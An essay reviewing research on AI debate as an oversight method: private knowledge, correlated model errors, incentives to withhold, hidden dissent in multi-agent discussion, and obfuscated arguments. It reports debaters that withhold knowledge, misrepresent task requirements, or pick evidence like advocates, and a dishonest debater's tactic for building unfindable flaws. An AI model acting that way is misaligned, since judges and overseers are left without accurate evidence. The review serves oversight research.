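No one can yet measure *η* for a pair of real systems. Young's analysis is theoretical and assumes a common space for both debaters' answers. Two systems with different architectures have no such space until someone aligns their internal representations, and the angles then depend partly on the alignment method. The assumption is most plausible for systems fine-tuned from the same base model on different material. Young expects short debates to be enough for such pairs, because fine-tuning probably creates few private directions and each round can convey one. Systems with different pretraining data might have many more, which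 would require longer debates.

### Why two copies of one system can still help

When the two debaters' subspaces are identical, *η* and the gain are both zero for any question. Young concludes that a debate between the two systems can then do no better than RLAIF on one of them. Young describes this as a result about systems with the same training data, but the proof requires identical subspaces, and Young acknowledges that differences in size or randomness in training can give systems trained on the same texts different subspaces.

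Irving and colleagues suggested using the same weights for both debaters so that neither could get away with lies the other couldn't refute. In Young's framework, this removes the whole advantage of debate, because two copies of one system know exactly the same things. Young argues that the earlier theoretical results on debate matter in practice only when debaters know different things.

That goes too far, because those results concern the gap in knowledge between the judge and the debaters, rather than between the two debaters. Irving and colleagues give the example of Go played by two copies of AlphaZero, which plays far better than any person. An amateur can learn from watching the game even though the second copy knows nothing that the first doesn't. The second copy helps because the judge knows so much less than either of them.

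The proof of their main theorem likewise never requires the two debaters to know different things. They replace the human judge with an algorithm that must run in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. The questions such a judge can answer alone make up the class P. With one adviser supplying a solution to check, the judge can handle NP, which includes questions like whether a very large sudoku has a solution. With two debaters who play optimally over polynomially many turns, the judge can handle PSPACE, which covers everything a computer could work out with a polynomial amount of memory, even if the computation took exponentially long. Most complexity theorists believe PSPACE is far larger than NP.

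Later theory keeps this assumption. In the doubly-efficient protocols of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, both debaters learn by self-play, and the judge has far less computing power than they do. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) ask how little of a debate such a judge needs to read. Suppose the answer to a question comes from a long series of simple logical operations that both debaters can carry out. Alice writes down the result of every operation, and Bob either accepts them all or points to one that is wrong. The judge reads where Bob is pointing, then checks Alice's result for that operation against its two inputs. For *s* operations, the judge reads at most log₂ *s* + 3 bits, or about 23 bits for a million.

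Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment on images of handwritten digits. Two debaters saw the whole image and used the same search method, so neither had more information or skill. One argued for the true digit and the other for a false one. The judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels, which the debaters took turns revealing. When shown six random pixels instead, the judge named the right digit 59.4 per cent of the time. The honest debater won 88.9 per cent of the time when the liar had to commit to one false digit in advance. The test was demanding because an image counted as a loss for the honest debater if any of the nine false digits could win. Young's formula gives the second debater a value of zero in this experiment.

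The two results are compatible because they use different baselines. Young compares a debate with the best single system and gives both a judge who scores every answer perfectly. That judge would reject a bad answer from Alice even if Bob didn't object, so Bob can contribute only knowledge. In the complexity results, the judge can't score the answer directly, so without Bob, Alice could claim whatever she liked. Bob is useful there because his objections make her false claims lose.

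However, a copy can object only to errors it recognises. If Alice knowingly misreports a result, her copy also knows the true one and can correct her. But if she is mistaken because her training data was wrong, her copy is likely to make the same mistake, so it won't object. The complexity results leave this problem out because they assume debaters with enough computing power to get everything right. For real systems, a debate between copies is much better at exposing lies than honest mistakes, and to catch those a developer needs a second debater that gets different things wrong.

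### How often AI systems make the same mistakes

Overlapping mistakes limit how much two systems can gain by pooling their answers. If each answers 70 per cent of questions correctly and their errors are independent, at least one of them is right on 91 per cent. If they always fail on the same questions, at least one is right on only 70 per cent, and no protocol that only combines their answers can exceed that.

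Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure of this overlap called CAPA, for chance adjusted probabilistic agreement. Two accurate systems often agree just because both are usually right, so CAPA counts only the agreement beyond what independent systems of the same accuracy would show. For example, on questions with four options, two independent systems that are each 70 per cent accurate would both be right 49 per cent of the time and pick the same wrong option 3 per cent of the time, so they would agree 52 per cent of the time. If they agreed 76 per cent of the time, their CAPA score would be (76 − 52) / (100 − 52), or 0.5. A score of 0 means they agree no more than independent systems would, and 1 is the maximum. The full measure uses the probability that each system gives to every option, not just its top choice.

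Goel and colleagues first tested whether AI judges favour systems like themselves. They had 39 systems write free-text answers to 8,707 questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of difficult problems in 14 fields. Nine AI judges then marked each answer right or wrong without an answer key. Judges gave higher marks to systems whose multiple-choice answers resembled their own, with an average correlation of 0.84. This is partly because accurate systems resemble good judges, but after controlling for accuracy the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, a judge from the Qwen family marked 71 per cent of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct, and 67 per cent of a Llama model's. On the multiple-choice version, the Llama model was more accurate, scoring 51 per cent to the Qwen model's 41.

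This suggests a risk in AI-judged debates that the judge will share one debater's blind spots, even when the two debaters differ usefully from each other. The judge would then tend to side with that debater on the questions where the other's knowledge was needed. Young assumes a perfect judge, which rules out this risk.

In a second experiment, Goel and colleagues tested whether one model can learn from another with different knowledge. They trained larger models on labels from smaller ones that had already learned the task, using 12 pairs of models and 15 language tasks. The larger models improved more when their initial answers were less like those of the smaller model. The correlation between similarity and improvement was −0.85, or −0.35 after controlling for the difference in accuracy between the two models.

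The experiment also gives a rough estimate of how much of the available knowledge the larger models gained. They started at an average accuracy of 75.1 per cent and gained 7.4 points from training on the smaller models' labels. Training on the correct answers would have gained them 11.2 points. If they had also kept everything that only the smaller model got right, the total gain would have been 14.1 points. So the smaller models' separate knowledge was worth about 3 points more than training on the correct answers alone. The larger models absorbed some of this knowledge. On test questions that the smaller model got right and a larger model trained on correct answers got wrong, the larger models trained on the smaller models' labels were right 42 per cent of the time.

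For the third experiment, Goel and colleagues grouped 130 models by accuracy and compared each model with similarly accurate ones from other developers. The more accurate models made more similar mistakes, both on MMLU-Pro and on Big Bench Hard, another set of reasoning tasks. The researchers were not sure why. Harder questions explained little of the trend, and it was stronger among models trained to follow instructions.

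Young cites this work as evidence that debate loses value as AI systems converge. The support is indirect because Goel and colleagues measured overlap in multiple-choice answers rather than angles between subspaces, found correlations only, and ran no debates. They mention debate as a topic to study once researchers have a good measure of similarity for free text.

Other data also show this overlap. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a question wrong. Across 71 models on the Helm leaderboard, this happened 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. Across 349 models on a HuggingFace leaderboard, the rate was 42 per cent, compared with 13 per cent for random choice. Models from the same company or with the same architecture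 agreed more, but accurate models had strongly correlated errors even when they shared neither. A developer who picks the two best available systems as debaters may therefore get less variety than expected, even if different companies made them.

Random choice is too low a baseline for how often two models' wrong answers coincide, since some wrong answers are more tempting than others. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) corrected for this by estimating from other models how often two wrong answers to each question would coincide. They studied 38 models, including newer ones such as GPT-5.6, on ten benchmarks. Unlike CAPA, their measure leaves out cases where both models are right, which give a developer little evidence about whether one model could catch the other's errors.

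They also looked for a way to predict shared failures without an answer key. They collected 50 responses from each model to each of 100 open-ended prompts, and measured how much space a compression program saved by compressing two models' responses together rather than separately. The program saves more when the texts have more patterns in common. They then removed the part of the result that came from using the same characters equally often. Pairs whose texts had less in common by this measure shared fewer failures on the benchmarks. The rank correlation between difference in text and shared failures was −0.216 (95 per cent interval −0.309 to −0.122), after controlling for the models' accuracy and for how similar their responses were in meaning. The correlation was negative on all ten benchmarks, but the data could rule out a correlation of zero on only four.

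That relationship is weak for choosing any single pair, but the extremes differ noticeably. On a scale where 0 means no more shared failure than chance, the most similar fifth or so of pairs averaged 0.167 and the most different averaged 0.086, so even the most different pairs failed together more often than chance. Similarity in meaning made almost no difference, with averages of 0.141 and 0.139 at the two ends, so a developer can't find a good second debater just by choosing one whose answers read differently.

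Tieman and Markou did not test whether picking dissimilar models improves a group's answers. Other researchers have mixed models in group discussions, where each model sees the others' answers and revises its own, usually with no judge and no reward for winning. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) reviews that literature and names a mix of different models as the most consistently positive factor. But in *M3MAD-Bench* (2026), which tested small models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, mixed teams mostly failed to beat the best single-model team.

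Mixed teams can even lose knowledge they started with. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), five copies of a Qwen model and five of a Llama model discussed hard questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark, for three rounds. At first, at least one of the ten had the right answer to 74.7 per cent of the questions. After the discussion, this fell to 65.0 per cent because models gave up correct answers. When each model instead reviewed its own answer without seeing the others', the figure rose from 74.7 to 81.3 per cent. Unlike these models, debaters are rewarded for defending a correct answer against the group, so a debate might lose less. But the result shows that putting two bodies of knowledge into the same conversation is not enough to produce the pooled answer that Young's formula assumes.

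## When the reward for winning leads debaters to withhold

In the earlier example with two debaters, Bob withheld a proof because it would have made him lose. A debater may also withhold knowledge that would not hurt its case, if it can get a larger reward by using its turn to argue for its own side. This matters most for questions like the drug trial plan, where the best answer combines something from each debater. Young analyzes such a question as a two-move game and calculates how large the reward for winning can be before the debaters stop combining what they know.

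### Contributing or playing for position

Alice moves first, and Bob sees her move before making his. Each debater can either contribute its best private knowledge to a joint answer or play for position, which means arguing for its own answer. The resulting answer scores *R* if both contribute, *P* if both play for position and *S* if only one contributes. *R* is the highest score. *S* is the lowest, because half of a joint answer is of little use while the other debater argues for something else. Each debater receives the answer's score, plus a bonus *λ* if it played for position.

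Suppose *R* = 1, *P* = 0.7, *S* = 0.2 and *λ* = 0.5.

| Alice | Bob | Score of the answer | Alice receives | Bob receives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Contributes | Contributes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Contributes | Plays for position | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Plays for position | Contributes | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Plays for position | Plays for position | 0.7 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

We can solve the game backwards, starting with Bob's reply. If Alice contributes, Bob gets 1 by contributing and 0.7 by playing for position, so he contributes. If Alice plays for position, Bob gets 0.2 by contributing and 1.2 by playing for position, so he plays for position too. Alice can foresee this, so she expects 1 from contributing and 1.2 from playing for position. She plays for position, even though Bob would have contributed if she had. Each debater then gets 1.2 instead of 1, while the overseer gets an answer worth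 0.7 instead of 1.

Young calls this a coordination failure, but only the overseer is worse off. In a prisoner's dilemma, both players would be better off if both cooperated, so repeated play or binding promises can help them cooperate. Here both debaters prefer the outcome they already reach, and would promise each other to keep playing the same way if they could. The overseer therefore has to change the reward to get a better answer.

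For Alice to contribute, two things must hold. Bob must be willing to follow her, which requires *R* > *S* + *λ*, and she must prefer mutual contribution to mutual positioning, which requires *R* > *P* + *λ*. Because *P* is larger than *S*, the second condition is the stricter one, and it gives Young's threshold:

*λ** = *R* − *P*

With these numbers the threshold is 0.3. *R* − *P* is also the overseer's gain when the debaters pool their knowledge, so the smaller that gain, the smaller the bonus needed to stop them pooling. In the earlier example, a debater scored 0.8 alone and a partner's private knowledge added about 0.006, so a bonus of 0.01 would be enough.

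The order of moves matters too. If the debaters choose simultaneously, with the same numbers, mutual contribution becomes an equilibrium, because a debater that deviates alone gets 0.7 instead of 1. Both playing for position is also an equilibrium, because deviating alone yields 0.2 instead of 1.2. The second looks more likely, since it gives both debaters a higher payoff and is less risky. A debater who thought the other equally likely to do either would expect 0.6 from contributing and 0.95 from playing for position. For that debater, contributing is better only if the bonus is below 0.15, half of Young's threshold.

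Taking turns therefore helps the overseer when the bonus is below 0.3, because Alice can contribute first and rely on Bob to follow. Between 0.3 and 0.8, it hurts the overseer because it removes the equilibrium in which both contribute. Above 0.8, that equilibrium doesn't exist whether or not the debaters take turns.

### How much depends on the form of the reward

The reward in Young's game is mixed. The debaters don't compete directly for anything, and both benefit from a better answer. Their combined payoff ranges from 0.9 to 2.4, so the game isn't zero-sum.

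We can make the game zero-sum by giving each debater a reward equal to its own payoff minus the other's. The score of the answer then cancels out, leaving only the difference in bonuses. Any positive bonus makes playing for position the best move, whatever the other debater does, so the threshold falls to zero. Young's result therefore understates the problem for a purely zero-sum debate.

But Young's game also assumes that contributing never helps a debater win, whereas in the earlier example Alice won the debate by proving A. The game applies to knowledge that would improve a joint answer without strengthening the case of the debater who has it.

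Another odd feature is that both debaters can collect the bonus, whereas a debate has one winner. Suppose instead there is a single prize of 0.5 on top of the shared score. If only one debater plays for position, that debater wins the prize. Otherwise each has an even chance of winning it. Mutual contribution is then worth 1.25 to each debater and mutual positioning 0.95, while taking advantage of a contributor is worth 0.7. Alice therefore contributes and Bob does the same, and he would take advantage of her only if the prize exceeded 1.6. So debaters can still pool their information when winning is rewarded, provided they also have a large enough stake in the quality of the answer. How large that stake must be depends on how the overseer rewards the winner.

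### Whether a debater can stall for ever

Young uses the earlier geometric picture to extend the model to debates with many rounds. In each round, Bob discloses one of his private directions and Alice adds it to her own. If Bob has *m* private directions and always discloses the most relevant one left, Alice has everything useful after at most *m* rounds.

If Bob wants to win, he may disclose something less relevant than the best thing he has. Young measures this with a revelation rate, *γ*, which compares the relevance of what Bob discloses with that of the best thing he could have disclosed, where relevance is the squared component along the ideal answer. The rate is 1 if he discloses the best thing he has and 0 if everything he discloses is irrelevant. Young states that if the rate never falls below some positive *γ*, Alice still eventually learns everything, but the number of rounds needed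 grows like *m*/*γ*. With ten private directions and a rate of 0.1, this would take on the order of 100 rounds. If the rate is zero, she learns nothing useful, however long the debate lasts.

Young suggests that a bonus above *λ** pushes the revelation rate towards zero, so that the debate stalls permanently. This is plausible, but Young doesn't derive the rate from the debaters' payoffs.

To stall forever, Bob also needs an endless supply of things to say. In the model he has only *m* private directions, and each new disclosure adds one direction to what Alice knows. If every turn must tell her something new, he can delay until the last of the *m* rounds at most, whatever his revelation rate was before that. With ten directions, he can make nine disclosures that have no bearing on the question, but the tenth must then include everything relevant that he knows. Young's longer times are possible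 only if some turns disclose nothing new, for example because Bob repeats himself.

A rule against repetition would therefore work only if the debate were long enough for debaters to run out of distractions. If the debate in this example stopped after five turns, Bob would never reach the relevant disclosure. The rule is most practical when the private knowledge is a short list of documents that the overseer can tick off. A language model can produce new and irrelevant facts almost without limit, and the judge may be unable to tell whether a point is new to the other debater.

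### Why a winning argument may tell the judge nothing

Young assumes a judge who scores answers perfectly. If the judge can't verify what the debaters say, competition may fail to inform the judge even when both debaters talk freely. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, consider a yes-or-no question, such as whether a piece of work contains an error. Alice argues that it does and Bob argues that it doesn't, and each wants to maximise the chance that the judge agrees with them. The judge knows their initial answers and reasons, and everything they add is cheap talk (unverifiable messages that don't directly affect payoffs).

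Suppose Alice can say the same things whether or not there is an error. The judge reacts only to what she says, so the message that works best when there is an error also works best when there isn't. She has no reason to let her argument depend on the truth, and neither does Bob. The judge then learns nothing from the debate and does just as well by ignoring it. Economists call this a babbling equilibrium. Such an equilibrium exists no matter how the judge reacts to arguments, so Chen and colleagues conclude that competition alone can't guarantee that the judge will end up knowing more than at the start.

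This claim is about the worst case, as Chen and colleagues say. The same game may have other equilibria in which the arguments are informative, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers have run competitive debates that helped the judge. The claim also applies only to cheap talk, not to checkable evidence.

Chen and colleagues also analyse discussions in which the participants have an incentive to agree. The participants leave out the points on which they differ, and the judge decides from what remains. Leaving those points out can't add information, and it makes the decision worse whenever they would have changed it. Suppose only Alice notices that a maths problem uses miles when the instructions asked for kilometres. If she and Bob settle on "no error" for the sake of agreement, the judge never learns that the units are wrong.

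Their alternative, ColMAD (collaborative multi-agent debate), keeps the disagreements in the transcript. In theory, it rewards each debater for how much its message reduces uncertainty about the truth, which is a form of contribution reward. Chen and colleagues prove that collaboration is at least as good as seeking consensus, which is at least as good as competition. However, they score competition by its worst equilibrium and the other two by their best. If they scored competition by its best equilibrium too, it could never be worse than having no debate, and the proof would no longer place it last. The theory therefore shows that competition offers no guarantee, but it doesn't show that collaboration is better.

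### Competition, consensus and collaboration in error detection

To compare the protocols in practice, Chen and colleagues had pairs of language models look for errors in 420 answers written by GPT-4. The answers were split equally between three tasks, which were writing a maths problem to a specification, checking claims against evidence, and deciding whether a question could be answered at all. One debater argued that the answer contained an error and the other that it didn't. The judge was the same model as the first debater and saw the whole task, so it was no weaker than that debater, and any private information lay in what each model could notice.

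They first estimated how much two models could gain from ideal pooling, which they defined as getting the right verdict whenever at least one model had it. Depending on the pair and the task, ideal pooling would remove between 18 and 77 per cent of the better model's errors. Pairs from different companies had more to gain.

Those figures probably overstate how much knowledge there was to pool. With only two possible verdicts, one of the models must be right whenever they disagree, even if both are guessing. Two models guessing independently at random would each be right half the time, and at least one would be right 75 per cent of the time. Ideal pooling would therefore appear to halve their errors, even though neither model knows anything.

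The table gives each protocol's F2 score, which combines the share of real errors the judge caught with the share of flagged answers that had errors. The score gives more weight to catching errors, and 100 is perfect. The first four rows are averages over ten runs, and the last two are from single runs.

| First debater (also judge) | Second debater | Better model alone | Competition | Consensus | Collaboration |
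| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | Llama 3.1 70B | 81.0 | 62.1 | 82.1 | 83.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | GPT-4o-mini | 81.0 | 71.0 | 82.4 | 83.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Mistral Small | 81.0 | 42.9 | 76.9 | 79.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Mistral Small | 77.3 | 60.8 | 77.2 | 79.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | DeepSeek-R1 | 82.2 | 24.9 | 79.2 | 82.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | DeepSeek-R1 | 81.7 | 57.0 | 81.6 | 84.7 |

Competition did worse than the better single model for every pair, by 10 to 57 points. Seeking consensus helped slightly when the two models were about equally good, but not when one was stronger, because the stronger model tended to give up correct judgements. Collaboration beat both other protocols for all six pairs and the better single model for four.

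The scores are a poor measure of pooled knowledge, though. About 62 per cent of the GPT-4 answers contained an error, so a checker that flagged every answer would score about 89, higher than anything in the table. A gain of two or three points over a single model may only mean the judge flagged more answers. Competition scored badly because the judge missed many real errors, which suggests the debater arguing for "no error" was often persuasive when wrong.

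Other parts of the study give better evidence that the arguments themselves differed. Competitive debaters misrepresented the task's requirements and made overconfident claims, while consensus-seekers mostly repeated each other. A separate rater checked the claims from cases where the models had initially disagreed. Collaboration had the largest share of supported claims, and competition had the largest share of contradicted ones. Swapping which of two models acted as judge changed the collaborative score by less than 0.1 points and the competitive score by more than 20.

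ColMAD skips the debate when both models give the same initial answer. The competitive version always went ahead, so one debater often had to argue against a verdict that both models had reached. To test whether this difference explained the results, Chen and colleagues let the competitive version skip those cases too. Its scores rose but stayed below those of collaboration for every pair of models.

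Another experiment used two copies of GPT-4o-mini as debaters and the much weaker Mistral 7B as judge, which is closer to the situation AI debate is meant for. Collaboration averaged about 74 and competition 53, while GPT-4o-mini alone scored 82, so neither protocol made up for the weaker judge.

None of these experiments tested a reward. Chen and colleagues created each protocol by prompting existing models. In ColMAD, each debater still defends an assigned answer, but its prompt tells it to supply what the other missed, accept valid points, quote its evidence and name a possible flaw in its own argument. There is no penalty for ignoring these instructions. Chen and colleagues mention training debaters on information gain as future work. The results show that models argue less misleadingly when asked to collaborate. A model trained to win might not respond to the same prompt, and a competitive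 debater trained against a judge who punishes false claims might argue better than these models did.

### Groups that fail to pool without a prize

Debaters may fail to pool information because of what they gain by winning or by agreeing, but groups also pool poorly in hidden-profile experiments, which involve no contest. A hidden profile is a group decision problem in which the facts everyone knows favour a wrong option, while facts scattered among the members reveal the right one. Stasser and Titus introduced the method in 1985 to study human groups. *Consilience* (2026), a paper on communication between AI agents, summarises a 2012 meta-analysis by Lu, Yuan and McLeod, which found that groups spent much more time on facts everyone knew than on facts only one member had. They were also less likely to find the right answer than groups whose members all had full information.

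Li, Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, built a set of 65 such problems for language models. In one of them, four agents choose where to evacuate people. They all know that West City, across a bridge, has well-supplied hotels, that East Town, through a tunnel, has shelter and volunteers, and that a mudslide blocks the walking trails to North Hill. Each agent also knows one further fact:

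- The river is just below the level of the bridge.
- A dam upstream is about to release water.
- A supply truck was heading for the tunnel.
- A massive fire is blocking the supply truck.

Together, these facts count against both the bridge and the tunnel. That leaves North Hill, which people can still reach by road. No agent can work this out alone, and nobody tells the agents that they have different information.

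Li and colleagues tested 15 models on the full set. Groups with the facts divided among the agents were right 30.1 per cent of the time after discussion, while single agents with all the facts were right 80.7 per cent of the time. The second figure is a practical version of the pooled-knowledge benchmark, with a real model in place of the perfect judge. Even the best group, of Gemini 2.5 Pro copies, reached only 67 per cent, compared with 98 per cent for that model with full information. On three of the problems, human groups reached 38.5 per cent after discussion, and people with full information reached 60.4 per cent.

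The size of the gap partly reflects how Li and colleagues chose the problems. Most came from an automatic process that kept a problem only if GPT-4.1 usually solved it with all the facts and usually failed with only some of them. Ordinary questions would mislead a group less often.

The agents used the facts well once they had them. On 18 of the problems, Li and colleagues forced each agent to put everything it knew into its first message. GPT-4.1 groups improved from 3.7 to 92.6 per cent and Gemini 2.5 Flash groups from 17.3 to 98.2 per cent. Telling agents to share all their information was less effective. On the three problems used for testing prompts, this instruction got GPT-4.1 agents to 46.7 per cent, well below the 73.3 per cent the model reached with full information.

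The agents agreed too early on an option that the shared facts supported, without asking what the others knew. They had nothing to gain from silence, so this isn't withholding in the sense used for debaters. A debater rewarded for overturning the current favourite would have a reason to look for facts against it, so some rivalry might help. Li and colleagues found mixed support for this. When they told one agent in four to take a dissenting stance, accuracy on a few of the problems rose from 23 to 49 per cent for GPT-4.1, but fell from 89 to 31 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had already been pooling information well.

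A structured discussion worked more reliably. In each of two rounds, every agent shared one or two relevant facts and gave one reason why the leading option might be wrong. Each agent then summed up the evidence and voted. For the three models tested, accuracy on the 18 problems rose from between 4 and 17 per cent to between 73 and 80 per cent. The protocol resembles debate in that every agent must argue against the leading option, but no agent gets a reward for winning.

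Agents are also slow to leave a majority when everyone has the same information. In *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, Wu, Li and Li (2025) gave small groups of agents logic puzzles about characters who always lie, always tell the truth or may do either. Discussion helped a lot overall, and on the easiest puzzles it raised the share of agents with a fully correct solution from 35 to 77 per cent. But an agent that began as part of a wrong majority rarely corrected itself. Two stronger models did so in 34.4 and 30.0 per cent of such cases, and a weak one in only 3.6 per cent. These corrections still contributed more to the final accuracy than any other kind of change.

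### When agents hide their disagreement

For a wrong majority to change its mind, somebody has to disagree out loud. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Discussion Gains Less When Dissent Is Withheld*, model what happens when agents privately disagree but publicly go along with the group. Suppose almost everyone in a large team is wrong and a few agents are right. In each round, a share *c* of the agents who disagree with the majority hide it, and a share *a* of those come to believe what they said. The team's correct minority shrinks by *c* × *a* as a result. The rest speak up, and the reconsideration that follows wins over some agents and loses others. If the net rate at which it corrects beliefs is *k*, the minority grows by (1 − *c*) × *k*. It grows overall only if the second amount is larger than the first, which means that *c* must be below a critical rate:

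*c** = *k* / (*k* + *a*)

For example, if *k* = 0.6 and *a* = 0.5, the team can recover as long as agents hide fewer than about 55 per cent of their disagreements. If hiding a view never changed what an agent believed, *a* would be zero and the team could recover as long as agents hid fewer than 100 per cent of them.

Mansuri and colleagues then tested nine models, including recent ones such as Gemini 3.8 Flash. In their main task, a panel of five agents chooses between two job candidates by counting positive findings. The findings known to everyone favour the weaker candidate by three to one. Most agents also hold two private findings for the stronger candidate and one for the weaker, so the weaker candidate leads by four to three on the findings they can see. The stronger candidate leads once the panel pools its findings. In each of three rounds, an agent publishes a recommendation and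 may disclose one private finding. In a separate query, the researchers ask the agent what it would answer if nobody else could see.

Agents hid more disagreement when told that the team valued cohesion, and less when told that a lone correct dissent was worth more than agreement. The further a team's rate of hiding was above its critical rate, the less it gained from discussion compared with a simple vote. The same pattern appeared on the problems from Li and colleagues and on a set of medical diagnoses, but was unclear on questions that required facts from several documents.

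To test whether hiding disagreement caused the loss, Mansuri and colleagues set how often agents hid it in four models. Making agents always side publicly with the majority nearly removed the gain from discussion. Making them always state their own view helped only GPT-4o-mini, because the other three models already gave nearly the same answers in public and in private. Mansuri and colleagues note that these private answers may not reveal what a model believes. Their equation leaves out the disclosure of new facts. It underestimated how often teams recovered from a wrong start, and the extra recoveries happened when agents disclosed private findings.

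Models that reason at length before answering hid less disagreement than GPT-4o-mini but were more selective about evidence. They tended to disclose findings that supported their own recommendation and withhold findings that pointed to the right answer. GPT-4o-mini, a weaker model, more often disclosed enough evidence to settle the question, and it gained more from discussion even though it used the evidence less well. The stronger models chose evidence much as an advocate would, although nobody had asked them to win. Training debaters to win could strengthen that habit, leaving the judge with even less of the evidence against each side.

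## Knowledge that debaters cannot get across or do not learn to use

In the cases so far, debaters could have disclosed what they knew but withheld it, either because disclosure would have left them worse off or because the group had already settled on an answer. A debater may also fail to disclose knowledge it has no reason to withhold. It may know that its opponent is wrong without being able to show where, or training may never teach it to use what it knows.

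### Knowing that an argument is wrong, but not where

In the prime-counting debate, Bob could always say which half of the range Alice had miscounted, because Irving and colleagues assumed he could count the primes himself. Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* (2020), an account of debates between people, describes what happens when Bob lacks that ability. They found that a dishonest debater can often build an argument with a fatal error that neither side can locate, which they call the obfuscated arguments problem.

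Their simplest example is RSA-2048, a number more than 600 digits long that is the product of two secret primes. A quick test shows that it isn't prime, but nobody knows a practical way to find its factors. Suppose Alice claims that it is prime and gives two sub-claims in support: it has no factor below some number X, and none above X except the number itself. Bob knows that at least one sub-claim is false, but he can't always tell which. If he could, he could keep halving the range until he found a factor, which nobody knows a practical way to do.

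This barely helps the judge. Suppose Alice's argument has 1,000 steps, all of which must be correct, and the judge has time to check ten. If one step is wrong and neither debater knows which, ten random checks will find it 1 per cent of the time. A judge who starts out 50 per cent sure that the argument is sound and finds no mistake should then be about 50.3 per cent sure. Bob may be certain that there is a mistake somewhere, but his saying so is cheap talk, because a dishonest Bob would say the same about a sound argument.

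Barnes and Christiano don't expect the RSA example to defeat a debate, because Bob might persuade the judge that testing for primality is much easier than factoring. The judge could then trust Bob's proof and discount Alice's. They were more worried by their physics debates, where they constructed obfuscated arguments for every question they had been studying. In their method, Alice picks a sub-claim that is probably true if her answer is right and about 50 per cent likely to be true if her answer is wrong, then argues that the sub-claim is true and supports her answer. By repeating this many times, a dishonest Alice collects false but plausible assumptions that make her answer easy to defend.

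Honest arguments in these debates didn't look very different. Barnes and Christiano drew two of them as trees, and each had about 30 claims with less than half of the tree complete. The judge often had to be at least 99 per cent sure of a single claim at the bottom to side with the honest debater on it, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to ask.

The problem is worst for expertise acquired in training. An expert can often be justifiably 90 per cent sure of an answer without being able to write, in a reasonable time, an argument whose every step a layperson could check. The expert's reasoning may be short because it uses concepts the layperson lacks or relies on intuition from many examples. Translating it into steps for the judge can make it so long and unfamiliar that the expert would no longer notice a mistake in it.

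Barnes and Christiano had found remedies for other tactics that stop an honest debater from getting a point across. For example, they proposed saving a copy of any debater that made an ambiguous statement, so that the opponent could later ask the copy what it had meant. The copy would have no access to the later debate, so it couldn't choose its answer to suit what had happened since. They had no remedy for obfuscation. They concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if it is small enough for random checks to find a single flaw, or robust enough that only many flaws would overturn it.

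### Giving a debater credit for being unsure

One response is to have the debaters write out the whole argument in a form that a person could check, as in the doubly-efficient protocols mentioned earlier, but this gives up the main efficiency gain of following only one branch. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, keep the branching, but Bob only has to estimate how likely each sub-claim is to be true, rather than find the false one. The main theorem in an earlier version had an error, which they have since fixed by changing one definition.

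Alice is the prover and Bob the estimator. The debate runs as follows.

1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob states the probability that the answer is yes. Alice receives a small reward that is larger the more probability Bob puts on her answer.
2. Alice bets that Bob's probability is too high or too low, or says that it is about right. She then splits the claim into sub-claims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the sub-claims, including how they depend on each other. A fixed rule works out what these imply for the original claim. If the result differs from Bob's earlier probability in the direction that Alice bet on, she gains an amount proportional to the difference. If it differs in the other direction, she loses that amount.
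4. Alice picks one sub-claim, and the debate continues with that one.
5. In the last round, a human judgement takes the place of Bob's estimates.

The game is zero-sum.

Suppose Alice defends a false claim that depends on ten sub-claims all being true. One is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob can say that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. He then gives each sub-claim a 90 per cent chance of being true and the main claim no chance, so his estimates are consistent. Alice has to pick a sub-claim and bet on it. If she bets that 90 per cent is too low and a human settles the matter, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, which averages to zero. Bob can therefore express his vague knowledge that something is wrong as estimates that Alice can't profit from.

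Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for any strategy Alice adopts, there is a Bob with not much more computing power than hers whose estimates she can't reliably tell apart from the truth. Two details of the proof make this less reassuring in practice. First, the bound on Bob's computation includes a factor of 2^(3*q), where *q* is the number of sub-claims in each split. That factor is 512 for three sub-claims but about a billion for ten. Second, the proof constructs Bob by repeatedly correcting his estimates against the true answers, which nobody has, so it shows that a good enough Bob exists but not how to train one.

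### What the stability condition excludes

A dishonest Bob can use the same trick against a true claim. Suppose all ten sub-claims are true and Alice's argument needs every one of them. Bob can again say that exactly one is false. He is completely wrong about the main claim, but his estimate for any single sub-claim is only 10 percentage points too low. If Alice splits one of these sub-claims into ten more, he can spread the error again and be only 1 point off on each.

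Brown-Cohen and colleagues limit this with a stability condition. An argument is *ρ*-stable if, whenever each sub-claim has at most a probability *ε* of being misjudged, the conclusion has at most a probability *ρε* of changing. Suppose the claim is that a majority of published studies support a drug, and 60 of 90 do. The conclusion changes only if at least 15 of the 60, or a quarter, are wrong. If each has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a 4 per cent chance of changing, even if the errors tend to occur together, so *ρ* = 4. An argument that needs all of its ten sub-claims has *ρ* = 10, and one that needs all of 1,000 has *ρ* = 1,000.

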